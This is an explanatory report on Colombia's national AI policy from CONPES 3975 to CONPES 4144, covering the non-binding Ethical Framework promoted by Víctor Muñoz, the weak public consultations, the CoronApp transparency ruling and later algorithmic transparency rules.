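# Criticism of Colombia's AI policy under Víctor Muñoz, and what became of the policy after 2022

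## Víctor Muñoz, CONPES 3975 and the Ethical Framework

Colombia adopted its first national policy on artificial intelligence (AI), known by its serial number, CONPES 3975, in November 2019 under President Iván Duque, who governed from August 2018 to August 2022. The policy called for an ethical code for AI systems, which the presidency issued in 2021 as the *Marco Ético para la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia*, the Ethical Framework. Víctor Muñoz, Duque's adviser on digital matters, promoted both. Critics objected that the framework was not binding, and that the government had barely consulted the public and had put innovation before rights. Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro, introduced a new policy, CONPES 4144, in February 2025.

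Muñoz is an industrial engineer who co-founded or invested in several technology companies, including 1DOC3, Fractal and Guarumo, according to the Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Víctor Muñoz*. Duque appointed him the government's first chief information officer in 2018, and he led the AI policy and the national cybersecurity strategy, according to Aspen Digital's *Víctor Muñoz*. He served in the presidency as high adviser for economic affairs and digital transformation. In 2021 he became director of the Administrative Department of the Presidency (DAPRE), which published the final framework.

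Muñoz explained the policy's purpose in *The Colombian case*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Tamayo and Guio, two of the framework's drafters. They called an ethical approach indispensable for "preventing risks and ensuring AI has positive impacts for users and society". They were concerned about discrimination, loss of civil liberties and weak data security, and cited cases from the region. In Rio de Janeiro, for example, a camera system mistook a woman for a fugitive and she went to prison. Governments everywhere had principles, they argued, but few had any means of applying them. The paper presented the Colombian framework as "the first document in Latin America on this subject with a practical approach", though not as a perfect solution.

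The three also defended soft law, official guidance that courts cannot enforce. They argued that it has simpler procedures than binding rules, can change with the technology, and makes companies more willing to use AI because they do not fear sanctions. They wanted the state, companies and civil society to decide together on both the goals and the means.

### What a CONPES document can do

CONPES, the Consejo Nacional de Política Económica y Social, is a council of the president, the vice-president and the ministers. The National Planning Department (DNP) drafts its papers and monitors their implementation. A CONPES document lists actions, the public body responsible for each, and their start and end dates. It takes effect only after the council approves it. The DNP stated this on the cover of CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a draft of the later policy.

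A CONPES document is not a law. Congress does not vote on it, and it creates no legal duties for companies and no claims that citizens could take to court. Even its authority over ministries is mostly administrative. The closing recommendations of CONPES 3975 use the verb *solicitar*, to request. The council requested that the technology ministry design an ethical framework and that every body involved give the plan priority in its own budget. CONPES 3975 also states that meeting the targets would depend on the funds available.

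The council did have a reporting system. Each body had to send the DNP seven half-yearly progress reports, from December 2019 to December 2022, and the DNP was to produce a closing report by 30 June 2023. These reports would show if a ministry had missed its deadline, but the plan set no penalty for that.

The status of the AI papers that followed was vaguer. Lucía Camacho Gutiérrez studied them for Fundación Karisma, a Colombian civil society organisation that works on human rights and digital technology. Colombia scored highly in international rankings for these papers, but Camacho Gutiérrez (2022) pointed out that the executive had issued them without following any recognised type of regulation. In her view, what to call them and what legal effects they had still needed to be discussed.

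### The policy of 2019

The council approved CONPES 3975 on 8 November 2019. CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) is mainly a plan for digitising the economy and the state. Its general objective is to increase "social and economic value" through digital transformation. It also has four specific objectives. The first three are to lower the barriers to digital technology in firms and public bodies, to create conditions for digital innovation, and to train people. The fourth, the only one that mentions AI, is to prepare Colombia for the economic and social changes that AI brings.

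CONPES 3975 justified the policy by citing Colombia's fall from 31st to 61st place in an e-government index between 2010 and 2018, and a forecast that AI could bring growth of at least 4.5 per cent of GDP a year for a decade. Among the risks, it singled out those to the labour market. It also admitted that Colombia had not yet put into practice the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the country had signed up to in May 2019. According to the document, this delay slowed innovation and kept Colombia from the full benefits of AI.

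The whole plan was to cost 121,619 million pesos, roughly 36 million US dollars at the time. The summary describes a five-year plan, but the budget covers only 2019 to 2022 and the last actions end in December 2022. Almost half of the money, 55,424 million pesos, was for the education ministry, a third was for the technology ministry, and 1,884 million pesos was for the presidency. The budget table has no figure for Colciencias, the science agency, although the council wanted it to open a permanent funding line for AI research. The table divides the cost by institution, not by action, so it does not show what share was meant for AI.

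When CONPES (2025) approved the successor policy, it counted 21 actions in the part of the 2019 plan that dealt with AI and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the drafters' term for the current merging of physical, digital and biological technologies. The 2019 plan does contain 21, with twenty under a heading on AI and one under a heading on other digital technologies. The following nine are most relevant to the later dispute.

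| Action | Body in charge | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical framework for AI | Technology ministry and presidency | Jan–Nov 2020 |
| Standards for inclusive AI systems | Technology ministry | Feb 2020–Dec 2021 |
| Help for regulators that set up AI sandboxes | Presidency | Jan 2020–Dec 2022 |
| Permanent finance for AI research | Colciencias | Nov 2019–Jun 2020 |
| Trials of AI in public services and decisions | Technology ministry | Jun 2020–Dec 2022 |
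| Study of AI's effect on jobs | Labour ministry | Nov 2019–Dec 2020 |
| International council of AI experts | Presidency | Jan–Oct 2020 |
| Report on rules that affect the AI market | DNP | Feb–Dec 2020 |
| Plan to follow up the OECD's recommendations | DNP | Feb–Dec 2020 |

The rest range from a cybersecurity policy and a campus for start-ups to courses for teachers and executives.

The council required the ethical framework to guide the design, development, use and evaluation of AI systems throughout the country. The framework had to develop at least the concepts of justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility and inclusion, together with the role of human rights. It also had to include "specific and concrete" mechanisms for complying with each principle. The technology ministry and the presidency were to hold working groups with scientists and academics and build consensus across sectors.

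### The Ethical Framework

Armando Guío Español, a consultant, alone wrote the first draft of the framework, *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Guío Español, 2020). CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, commissioned it for Muñoz's office, and Muñoz was one of its three reviewers. The draft, dated August 2020, is labelled a "document for discussion" and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official views of the government or of CAF.

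Guío argued that starting with ethics would set limits on AI while disturbing innovation less than regulation would. Meanwhile, the state could gather evidence that might justify regulation later. He did not expect the government to adopt the principles through a binding rule at first, but he recommended that it constantly review whether they needed some legal instrument.

The draft has ten principles: transparency, explanation, privacy, human control, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the prevailing rights of children and adolescents, and social benefit. Guío used a scheme from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo to explain each principle separately for the data a system uses, its algorithms, and the practices of the people who build and run it.

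The non-discrimination principle shows the kind of work this meant for a public body. Suppose an agency uses a model to select subsidy applications for fraud checks. For data, its staff should check the records for prejudice before using them, both in their content and in how they were classified. For algorithms, they should continuously monitor the model's false positives (honest applicants it flags) and false negatives (frauds it misses), and find out whether sex, race, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation affects them. If the model flags 120 of 1,000 honest women and 40 of 1,000 honest men, the overall false positive rate is 8 per cent, but the rate for women is three times the rate for men. For practices, the agency should include a diverse group in the design, draw up impact matrices to detect discrimination early, and consider a way to withdraw a discriminatory system immediately.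 Only humans could make decisions that limited the rights of a historically marginalised group, and those decisions had to comply with human rights law.

Guío offered fifteen tools to help with this work, most of them from abroad. They include a government-wide survey of algorithms modelled on New Zealand's, algorithm audits, data cleaning, privacy impact assessments and internal codes of conduct. Another is "smart explanation", which means that an agency explains an automated decision only where the benefit exceeds the cost. Agencies could choose the tools that suited them.

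For two measures of accuracy, however, Guío used the word "obligatory" and wanted them in place before anyone deployed a system. One is the confusion matrix, a table that sets a model's true and false positives (TP, FP) beside its true and false negatives (TN, FN). The other is the F1 score, which condenses part of that table into a single number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A score of 1 means the model found every case it was looking for and raised no false alarms. Neither measure reveals discrimination unless the agency calculates it separately for each group, as the principle of non-discrimination would require. The draft had no legal force, so "obligatory" could only mean strongly advised.

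The final text listed Elena Tamayo Uribe, P. Gómez Ayerbe and M. P. Mujica as new authors alongside Guío, and DAPRE published it in the year Muñoz became its director. It now had nine principles, because the drafters had merged transparency with explanation. Muñoz and colleagues counted eight tools and gave most attention to one missing from the 2020 draft, a national register of algorithms modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki. Public bodies would enter each AI project in the register with a description, its ethical risks, the steps they had taken against those risks and against discrimination, and a contact address for citizens. Bodies that ignored the principles would face no sanction. Muñoz and his co-authors relied instead on public bodies competing for reputation, "motivating them to implement ethical principles without needing to regulate".

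Bogotá's health department, the Secretaría Distrital de Salud (2023), similarly presented the framework to its readers as a set of recommendations.

The date of the final text is uncertain. Karisma dates it to October 2021, while the council's CONPES 4144 gives March 2021, as does Universidad Externado's summary of that policy, *Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025). The presidency circulated more than one version in 2021, so each date may be right for a different version. On either date the framework was late, since the council had wanted it by November 2020. Criticism of the 2020 draft, which had ten principles and fifteen tools, may not apply to the text that DAPRE issued.

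### Companion papers and later events

Several other papers described institutions and tools to support the framework. One proposed an AI task force inside the presidency, including an ethicist, to carry out the policy and help public bodies use AI. Another covered the international council, whose foreign experts were to advise the government on policy and standards. A conceptual model for regulatory sandboxes explained how regulators could run supervised trials of a new technology under adapted rules, as Colombia was already doing with cryptocurrency deposits and withdrawals. A paper on data governance was part of the council's plan for a national data infrastructure and for data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on other people's behalf.

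Under Petro the presidency brought out an ethics guide of its own for public bodies, Presidencia de la República's *Uso responsable de la IA*. The main dates are these:

- **2018:** Duque appoints Muñoz chief information officer.
- **8 November 2019:** The council approves CONPES 3975.
- **August 2020:** Guío's draft of the Ethical Framework appears.
- **2021:** Muñoz becomes director of DAPRE, and DAPRE issues the final framework.
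- **August 2022:** Petro takes office; the last actions of CONPES 3975 run out in December.
- **12 February 2024:** The science ministry presents a roadmap for AI. MinCiencias (2024) also announces that it will ask the DNP for technical support towards a new CONPES document.
- **6 August 2024:** The DNP completes a second draft of the new policy.
- **14 February 2025:** The council approves CONPES 4144, which builds on CONPES 3975 and runs to 2030, as Digital Watch's *Colombia’s national AI policy* notes.
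- **2026:** Colombia begins the year without a comprehensive AI law, and Petro's term ends in August.

Critics made three charges. The first was that the framework was not binding, so Ulrich Astaiza (2023), in *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio*, called for a mandatory ethical and legal framework. The second was that the government heard little from the public. Camacho Gutiérrez found that its consultations hardly went beyond inviting written comments. The third was that the government put innovation before rights, promoting AI as a source of growth while leaving the protection of the people it affects to voluntary guidance.

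## Whether the policy bound anyone, and whether it put innovation before rights

### Guidance without a duty to comply

Critics concluded that state agencies could ignore the principles in the Ethical Framework without consequence. The framework describes itself as a non-mandatory guide for the national public sector. No public body was responsible for checking whether ministries followed it, and a ministry that ignored it broke no rule.

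William Ulrich Astaiza, a law lecturer at the Universidad Autónoma del Cauca, argued for a binding alternative in *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio*. He found the framework interesting and advanced, but said it did not do enough to demand compliance. His central idea is the "defective algorithm", a program that is technically sound and does what its maker wants, yet produces unconstitutional results because the programmer took no account of fundamental rights. Article 4 of the constitution obliges everyone in Colombia to respect it, so he wanted the law to treat that omission as a defect that makes someone liable, in the public or the private sector. He proposed that Congress pass a code for people who build AI, modelled on Law 1123 of 2007, which sets ethical duties for lawyers, with penalties that run from a reprimand to the loss of the right to practise.

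Ulrich Astaiza overstated one premise, that Colombia had a "total absence" of rules. Law 1581 of 2012 already governed personal data, and Law 1712 of 2014 gave everyone a right to access public information, though Colombia did lack a law that dealt with AI directly. He also relied on foreign examples, such as an undisclosed algorithm that some United States courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant. These examples show that similar problems could arise in Colombia, but they aren't evidence that any had.

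Daniel Castaño, another Colombian legal scholar, traced the main practical problems of digital ethics to confusion about its non-binding nature, in a passage that Camacho Gutiérrez cites. The academics she interviewed were unsure whether the government's AI papers created new duties, and for whom. The framework described itself as soft law, but she found no explanation of what that meant in practice. An official who reads that privacy is a voluntary principle may forget that the data protection law makes it compulsory. During the consultation, one regional organisation reminded the government that human rights duties already bind states, whereas ethical recommendations do not.

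Camacho Gutiérrez also asked several people in the private sector whether the framework had affected their work or imposed conditions on their projects with public bodies. They said its publication had neither interested nor worried them, mainly because they did not understand what the government wanted from it. Several said they had begun discussing the ethics of algorithms internally, on their own initiative. Her question about joint projects matters most, because an agency can make voluntary guidance compulsory by writing it into a contract, and these interviewees reported no such condition. However, she interviewed only a dozen people across all sectors and published in 2022, soon after the final text appeared.

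The charge applies less well to the rest of the policy. Camacho Gutiérrez noted that the government measures public bodies against the targets in a CONPES document, and that citizens can demand an account of the results. She also mentioned a March 2021 circular on cloud services, AI, digital security and data, which the presidency classed as regulation.

### The state's verdict and the replies to it

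In February 2025 the state largely conceded the point. In CONPES 4144, approved that month, the CONPES council wrote that Colombia had no tools to encourage, verify or measure the use of the framework's mechanisms, and that the framework predated the surge in generative AI. Later in the document the council criticised ethical frameworks in general for failing to provide for such tools, but a footnote there refers to UNESCO and OECD principles, so the earlier passage is the evidence against the Colombian framework.

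A national register of algorithms, which Muñoz and his co-authors had planned, could have done some of this work, as could a public dashboard of AI projects. According to the council, nothing was doing it by February 2025. The council had a motive to stress gaps that its new policy would fill. But Petro had by then governed for two and a half years without closing this one, so he and Duque were both responsible for the failure.

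This gap also undermines the drafters' defence of soft law. Guío planned to gather evidence before regulating, and Muñoz hoped that public bodies would compete for reputation. Both approaches require someone to record what agencies do. Without such records, the government could not learn whether voluntary guidance worked, and the public could not tell which agencies were careful.

The council also found that CONPES 3975 had not specifically addressed governance models for AI, meaning arrangements for who decides, who coordinates and who checks. This is slightly harsh, since the 2019 plan did provide for an international council of experts, and a mission of ten international experts worked for Colombia in 2021 and 2022. But the mission's three projects were a platform for AI skills, a policy laboratory on work and gender, and a roadmap for using AI in sustainable development, and none involved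 inspecting the systems that agencies used.

Defenders of the policy can point to two decrees from 2022, which, unlike the framework, bind the administration. Decree 1263, on standards for the digital transformation of public bodies, repeated part of the framework's content. Decree 1389 established a governance model for the state's data infrastructure, the subject of one of the companion papers. Some of the soft-law programme therefore became law, and the claim that the policy bound nobody is too broad. The complaint about checking still stands, though, because the council mentioned Decree 1263 just before reporting that the tools were missing.

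Defenders of the policy can also cite OECD studies from 2023 that, according to the council, singled out Colombia's formal bodies for coordinating AI policy, such as the Technical Committee for Digital Transformation and the Digital Economy. But coordinating policy is different from enforcing it, and Decree 2212 of 2023 then changed the structure and scope of these bodies. The council concluded that Colombia still needed bodies with clear powers that could promote ways of verifying compliance.

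Congress did not pass the binding code that Ulrich Astaiza wanted, though its members introduced at least seven AI bills in the 2023–2024 session. Some sorted AI systems by risk, some relied on self-regulation and others targeted particular uses. The council took these differences as a sign that the country had not agreed on its priorities.

### Growth targets and rights principles

The charge that innovation came before rights fits CONPES 3975 better than the Ethical Framework. The 2019 plan aimed to create economic and social value, and its justification was a growth forecast. Of the nine actions listed earlier, only the ethical framework and the standards for inclusive AI directly concern the people an AI system makes decisions about. The study of jobs concerns workers. Most of the others finance AI, test it or make it easier to bring to market, and none gives people a way to contest an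 automated decision.

The timing supports the same conclusion. The technology ministry could begin trials of AI in public services and decisions in June 2020, but the ethical framework was not due until November. DAPRE did not issue the final text until March or October 2021, so trials could have run for nine to sixteen months without it.

The framework includes many rights, from non-discrimination to the protection of children. But Guío's draft also contained "smart explanation", which weighed the benefit of explaining a decision against the cost. Under this test, an agency can withhold an explanation when it is expensive to provide, which is often when the system is hardest to understand. For someone who has lost a subsidy, an explanation may be the only way to discover an error.

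One of the draft's two reasons for having an ethical framework was the need for social limits that would disrupt innovation less. Camacho Gutiérrez asked what was wrong with the existing limits, set by regulation, that such a framework would fix. She also noticed that the later versions left out the whole justification. The drafters may have accepted the criticism or just shortened the text, but Muñoz's 2021 paper still defended soft law, partly because it spares companies the fear of sanctions.

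Ulrich Astaiza came closest to saying that the policy put innovation before rights. He called it unacceptable that technologies which monitor or profile people without authorisation could circulate without consequences, and he objected to programmers' unlimited freedom. But he was criticising the lack of a law, and he did not accuse Duque's government of choosing growth over rights. Camacho Gutiérrez only implied the charge through her questions about the draft, because her subject was public participation.

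It is easier to defend the milder claim that the government wrote rights into its policy but gave them weaker support than its economic aims. The half-yearly reports to the DNP could show whether officials had finished the framework on time, but they were not designed to show whether anyone used it.

### Systems already in use

PretorIA is a tool at the Constitutional Court. The court receives *tutelas*, fast-track claims that anyone can bring to protect a fundamental right, from all over the country and chooses some for review. The tool was first announced as Prometea, an AI system that would relieve congestion in case selection. Saavedra and Upegui studied it in 2021 for two rights organisations, Dejusticia and Derechos Digitales. According to Camacho Gutiérrez, they found that meetings to explain the tool to outside groups took place only after its launch.

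This is evidence of late consultation, but it does not show that the tool harmed any claimant. Because the court belongs to a separate branch of government, even a binding framework from the presidency might not have covered it. A law passed by Congress could have, which supports Ulrich Astaiza's choice of remedy.

Camacho Gutiérrez's interviewees named other public systems, including BETO, Sofía, Océano and Watson. They could not reconcile these with the framework's principle of transparency and explanation, because they had found no public information on how the systems worked or affected people's rights.

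Later figures suggest that these examples were typical. Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0*, counted 400 automated decision-making systems in Colombia's public sector. Of these, 355 were in operation or on trial, spread over 166 public bodies. About 63 per cent of the active systems used AI. The rest used robotic process automation, software that carries out routine steps. Some 69 per cent handled personal data. The researchers, at the Universidad de los Andes, then looked for public information about the active systems:

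| Public information on | Share of active systems |
|---|---|
| Who paid for the system | 13% |
| The contract, on the state procurement platforms | 14% |
| Results | 23% |
| The amount invested | 28% |

Agencies adopted systems fastest between 2020 and 2022, adding 55 a year on average, while the government was drafting and promoting the framework. Use grew much faster than openness, as critics of voluntary transparency would expect. The growth also coincided with the pandemic, so the figures cannot show that the policy caused it. Twelve of the systems that began in 2020 belong to the comptroller's office, which audits public spending and does not answer to the president. A missing contract or budget is a failure of accountability, but does not by itself prove that a system violated anyone's rights.

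#### CoronApp

The clearest test concerns CoronApp, the government's pandemic app. On 6 August 2020 Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the National Digital Agency for the app's source code. The agency refused on 14 October, a week after the presidency closed its first round of comments on a draft framework that listed transparency among its principles. The agency argued that releasing the code would put users' data at risk and that the app was unfinished, and it later also cited copyright. Upegui replied that the code contained no personal data and that the app had been in use for months. He filed a *tutela*, a legal action to protect constitutional rights, but two courts rejected it in early 2021.

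The Constitutional Court overturned those decisions on 26 February 2025, in *Sentencia T-067/25*. Under Law 1712, an agency that withholds public information must prove that release would cause a present, probable and specific harm, and that this harm outweighs the public interest. The court held that the agencies had proved neither. They could have protected users by storing personal data separately and controlling access to it.

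In its technical advice, the Universidad Nacional had warned that publishing code can expose weaknesses to attackers, but the DNP had told the court that release would not expose users to phishing, because phishing deceives people and does not depend on the code. The court did not create an unlimited right to the state's software. It said that in other cases a meaningful explanation, a partial release or an outside audit might strike a better balance.

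The court gave the health ministry fifteen working days to hand over the code with its full version history. By then four and a half years had passed since the request, and the app was no longer in use.

The CoronApp case is strong evidence for the criticism that the policy lacked enforcement. The health ministry was still asking the court to reject Upegui's claim in 2022, after DAPRE had issued the final framework, so the principle of transparency had not changed the ministry's position. It took a statute and a judge to bind the agencies involved, because the framework could not. The case is weaker evidence that the policy put innovation before rights, since the agencies defended secrecy on grounds of privacy, security and copyright.

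The court also ordered general guidelines on algorithmic transparency within six months, and the inspector general and the ombudsman issued them on 30 September 2025 as *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo, 2025). The two offices define a directive as binding within the public administration, although it does not directly create rights or obligations as an individual administrative act would. Every public body must publish the purpose and developer of each system it uses, the kinds of data the system processes and where people can object.

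Stricter duties apply to systems that allocate benefits, predict fraud or crime, profile people or help provide services to children. The agency must analyse the likely impact of such a system before launch, and publish the main findings and the criteria the system uses. All the bodies covered must also complete a yearly survey, and the two offices and the National Digital Agency are to publish the results each March.

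The directive reverses the logic of "smart explanation". An agency must now disclose information unless it can prove a harm that the law recognises, and expense is not a listed ground for refusing. But the directive would not close every gap that Gutiérrez and colleagues found. An agency could publish everything on the minimum list without disclosing a system's cost, funding or results.

The Constitutional Court had already limited the judiciary's use of AI in a 2024 ruling on a case that a mother brought against a health insurer on behalf of her child. It held that AI cannot replace the judge, and that courts using AI take on duties of transparency, responsibility and data protection (Corte Constitucional, *La inteligencia artificial (IA) no puede sustituir al juez*, 2024).

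### What the rankings measure

Colombia's place in international rankings seems to tell in the policy's favour. CONPES collected four of them in 2025, and they disagree widely.

| Index and edition | Colombia's place | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2023 | 53rd of 193 | How prepared governments are to adopt AI |
| Latin American AI Index, 2023 | 5th of 12 | Enabling conditions, research and adoption, governance |
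| Global AI Index, 2023 | 48th of 62 | Investment, innovation and implementation |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2024 | 48th of 138 | Respect for human rights and ethical principles |

The rankings disagree partly because they cover different sets of countries. A rank of 48th is in the bottom quarter of 62 countries but well inside the top half of 138. The rest of the disagreement comes from what each index counts. Oxford Insights, which compiles the readiness index, gave Colombia 57.85 points out of 100 in 2023, the average of its scores for governance (74.98), data and infrastructure (63.30) and the technology sector (35.28). The governance score therefore raises the total. In the Global AI Index, by contrast, Colombia scored 1.30 points out of 100 for research, development and innovation in 2023.

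The high mark for governance is weak evidence against the critics, because it measures whether a country has rules and gives little indication of whether agencies obey them. The council attributed the mark mainly to existing rules on matters such as data protection, cybersecurity and regulatory experiments. On the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 19 areas, governance was among the dimensions where Colombia compared worst with the global average in 2024. Colombia scored zero on that index for cultural and linguistic diversity.

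All four editions predate CONPES 4144, and none was designed to test whether Colombian agencies followed the Ethical Framework. Camacho Gutiérrez had also objected in 2022 that the rankings credited Colombia for its framework and expert groups, but none of them assessed what part citizens had played in drawing up the policy.

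## Who was consulted, in 2020–2021 and in 2024

### The standard for a consultation

Colombians have a right to comment on rules that the executive drafts. Camacho Gutiérrez explains that public bodies must publish each draft with a memorandum on its purpose, background and likely impact, and announce how and by when people can respond. The few exceptions include urgent military and police measures. In 2014, however, the CONPES council found that officials consulted passively, doing little more than collecting written comments by a set date. The council wanted public bodies to put their consultations on one website, the Sistema Único de Consulta Pública (SUCOP).

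In 2017 the DNP issued a guide to public consultation, written with the technology ministry. It divides the process into three phases. During planning, officials define the problem, consider whether it needs a rule, identify the groups with an interest in it, and choose the method, channels and timetable. During the consultation, they publish this plan and encourage people to take part, using digital tools to reach more of them. During analysis and reply, they publish the comments and answer them, though not necessarily one by one, use them to identify the draft's strengths and weaknesses, and evaluate whether the consultation worked. The DNP also made co-creation a key feature of the process, meaning that the public should help design a policy and not just react to a finished text.

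The guide covers rule-making, whereas the AI papers were soft law. Camacho Gutiérrez argued that the government should still have consulted properly on them, because the OECD had urged Colombia to strengthen participation in all policy-making. The DNP already consulted this way on some CONPES documents. For the 2021 policy on economic recovery, it involved people from the time it defined the problem, held virtual working groups and published what it had learned. But she conceded that citizens would find it hard to enforce these standards for soft law, particularly because the guide is soft law too. Failing to follow the guide is therefore evidence of poor practice but doesn't show that the government acted illegally.

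### Seven AI papers checked against the guide

In her 2022 study for Karisma, Camacho Gutiérrez compared the consultations on seven AI papers with the guide. She searched government websites and social media accounts, and read the presidency's answers to information requests and the spreadsheets in which officials replied to comments. She also interviewed twelve people from universities, companies, civil society and one government body.

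| Paper | Dates published for the call | Written replies published |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical Framework | Both, later changed | Yes |
| AI task force | None | No |
| Model for regulatory sandboxes | None | Yes |
| International council of experts | None | Yes |
| Data governance model | Closing date only | No |
| Technology ministry's digital transformation framework | Opening date only | No |
| Privacy sandbox for AI projects | Both | Yes |

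She searched SUCOP for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "Ethical Framework" and "sandbox" and found none of the seven consultations. Officials had posted the calls on their own institutions' websites, and did not publish a schedule for the work after the closing date for any of them. On Twitter, the calls on the Ethical Framework and the sandbox model were shared from Muñoz's personal account. People who did not follow him or check the presidency's website could easily have missed them.

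The exception was the privacy sandbox, which the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, Colombia's data protection authority, ran with the presidency's digital office. The authority sorted the 17 contributions by type of participant, reported what share of the comments dealt with each topic, and promised specific improvements to the text. The Ethical Framework drew far more material, but the authority's work showed that the same government could follow much of the guide for a non-binding paper.

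### The consultation on the Ethical Framework

The presidency's call for comments was open from 20 August to 7 October 2020, almost seven weeks. The web page later showed a closing date of 11 June 2021, with no record of the change. By then the science ministry was running its own consultation on a second version.

The presidency counted at least 273 comments on the first version, from public bodies, companies, academics, civil society and individual citizens. Officials replied in writing, but put these replies in the same spreadsheet as their replies about the sandbox model, which made both sets hard to follow. They did not analyse the comments by interest group or identify which ones had changed the text. They also did not report how many participants came from outside the capital or whether minorities took part.

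The presidency published the draft as a scanned image, so readers could not search it or copy passages into their comments. Interviewees from every sector objected, and pointed out that this was worst for people with disabilities.

Other comments concerned how the draft was written. One commenter objected that a single consultant had written it for an international financial institution, under the supervision of officials, and called the result a monologue. The facts are right, since Guío wrote the draft alone for CAF. A Colombian health organisation wanted the country to define its own model collectively instead of adapting foreign principles. A robotics centre proposed that Colombian society choose the principles according to its needs, and a regional internet organisation asked the drafters to use Latin American research.

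Interviewees who had read the replies thought officials had mostly defended the draft. "An Excel is not dialogue," one of them said. All the interviewees except the public officials felt that inviting written comments did not amount to participation. Some also complained that the sectors hardly met, with civil society and industry each talking among themselves.

#### The roundtables

In addition to the written comments, participants discussed the framework at six online roundtables, whose hosts included the education ministry, the Inter-American Development Bank and CAF. The published summaries were brief, and only one gave the number of participants.

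The sixth was a roundtable in late November 2020 at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The first call for written comments had closed several weeks earlier. According to the centre's *BKC Policy Practice on AI Hosts Expert Review of Colombia’s AI Ethical Framework* (2020), more than 25 participants from around the world discussed the parts of the draft that concerned young people. The centre described the event as part of a larger consultation that Duque had launched.

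The Berkman Klein Center's *Summary Report of Expert Roundtable on Colombia's Draft AI Ethical Framework* (2021) grouped their advice into four areas. The participants wanted the principle on young people to adapt to different contexts and to balance protection with provision and empowerment. They also recommended a dialogue among all interested groups about how to carry out the framework, and legal and policy measures to support it. The centre sent the results directly to Guío.

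This was useful expert advice but a poor substitute for hearing the Colombian public. Only one of Camacho Gutiérrez's twelve interviewees had taken part in the roundtable, by closed invitation, and the detailed summary was in English. The review was also not fully independent, because Guío was an affiliate and former fellow of the centre, which said his work there had directly shaped the framework's focus on youth.

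#### The government's account

Muñoz and colleagues described the process much more favourably, as an example of "collaborative governance", the joint decision-making they advocated. By their account, the government prepared a first draft from a study of efforts around the world, then invited international organisations, NGOs, companies, students and university leaders to discuss it. Companies could show regulators where a tool might hinder innovation, while universities stressed the need to teach ethics in AI courses. The conclusions of each roundtable, they wrote, "were implemented into what is now the Ethical Framework".

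The three authors were judging their own work, and when they described the tables they did not name any principle or tool that had changed as a result. The discussions began only after a complete draft existed, which confirms part of the criticism. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledged that some citizens have more resources than others to take part in such exercises, and that some may not hear of them in time. Camacho Gutiérrez's findings on publicity suggest that the second problem had occurred in Colombia.

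Her study also has weaknesses. Karisma had taken part in the consultations, and she wrote that its view of them was close to that of her interviewees. Her dozen interviewees cannot represent everyone who commented. She showed that participants had no way of seeing what their comments had achieved, but she left open how much the comments had influenced the final texts, which would require tracing each change back to a contribution.

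However, the findings about dates, SUCOP and written replies do not depend on the interviews, and other researchers could check them. Businesses as well as activists complained. In the government's spreadsheet, a large technology company called for a national dialogue that would reach beyond specialists, and suggested a permanent forum with civil society and the private sector. The head of a national business association wanted people with varied views and experience to be involved in governing AI.

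In a 2020 DNP survey, just over 60 per cent of respondents said they wanted to take part in designing the executive's rules, and more than half thought all interested parties should be involved.

### The draft policy of August 2024

Petro's government had a chance to consult better on its own AI policy. The Departamento Nacional de Planeación (DNP), which drafted that policy, was also responsible for the consultation guide, which it revised in 2023 as *Guía para realizar la consulta pública en el proceso de producción normativa*. The new version keeps the same three phases as the previous one and sets out eight criteria, including clear language, accessibility and a reply to participants. Under the guide, officials should explain why they did or did not take comments into account. The DNP recommended using SUCOP but did not make it compulsory.

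The revised guide lists a minimum consultation period of fifteen calendar days for draft rules that the president signs, but none for CONPES documents. It also cites international minimums, which generally range from eight days to twelve weeks.

The DNP published the draft AI policy on 6 August 2024 and asked for comments by 15 August. Ten signatories wrote to the DNP the same day to ask for an extension to 28 August. They included Karisma, the press freedom foundation FLIP, the internet centre at the Universidad del Rosario, and Juan David Gutiérrez, one of the researchers who counted the state's automated systems. They pointed out that officials had been working on the document since January and warned that the government might repeat the mistakes of earlier consultations.

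The signatories slightly exaggerated when they described the period as less than a working week. They had six working days after the day of publication, counting the deadline and excluding the public holiday on Wednesday 7 August. But nine calendar days was very short for a national policy that would run to 2030. It was less than the minimum for a text that the president signs, and the DNP's guide advises against consulting over public holidays. Duque's presidency had allowed 48 days for consultation on the first draft of the Ethical Framework.

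The legal case for an extension was weaker. The signatories invoked the fifteen-day rule for presidential texts, but asked for a proportionate period as a matter of good practice. Fifteen calendar days would have ended on 21 August, and they wanted a week more than that. The government had time to grant it, since the council did not approve the policy until six months later.

#### What the participation figures show

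The government did much of its consulting before it published the draft. CONPES reported more than 15 national and regional technical meetings with 150 representatives of public bodies, companies, universities, international organisations, civil society and the public. These meetings produced more than 200 proposed actions. CONPES said they helped identify the problems and shape the policy's vision and actions.

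That is an improvement on 2020, when Guío completed a draft before the discussions started. But if each representative attended one meeting, the average attendance was only about ten. The 150 representatives also include people from public bodies, and the council's summary does not divide them by sector. Nor does it identify which of the final plan's 106 actions came from the 200 proposals.

Karisma joined one of the consultation sessions on 22 May 2024. That session would count towards the government's total, but Karisma's attendance does not show that it influenced anything. The signatories' letter described the session as a narrow exercise about proposals for implementation, which left no room for the participants' wider concerns. In July, commenting to the DNP on a different consultation, Fundación Karisma (2024) had argued that informing or involving people is often symbolic and does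 not necessarily let them participate effectively.

The technology ministry (MinTIC) provided another opportunity for discussion at a national AI summit on 6 August. MinTIC's proceedings list specialised round tables on subjects such as education and the conditions AI needs to develop. But the draft came out the same day, so participants had little or no time to study it first.

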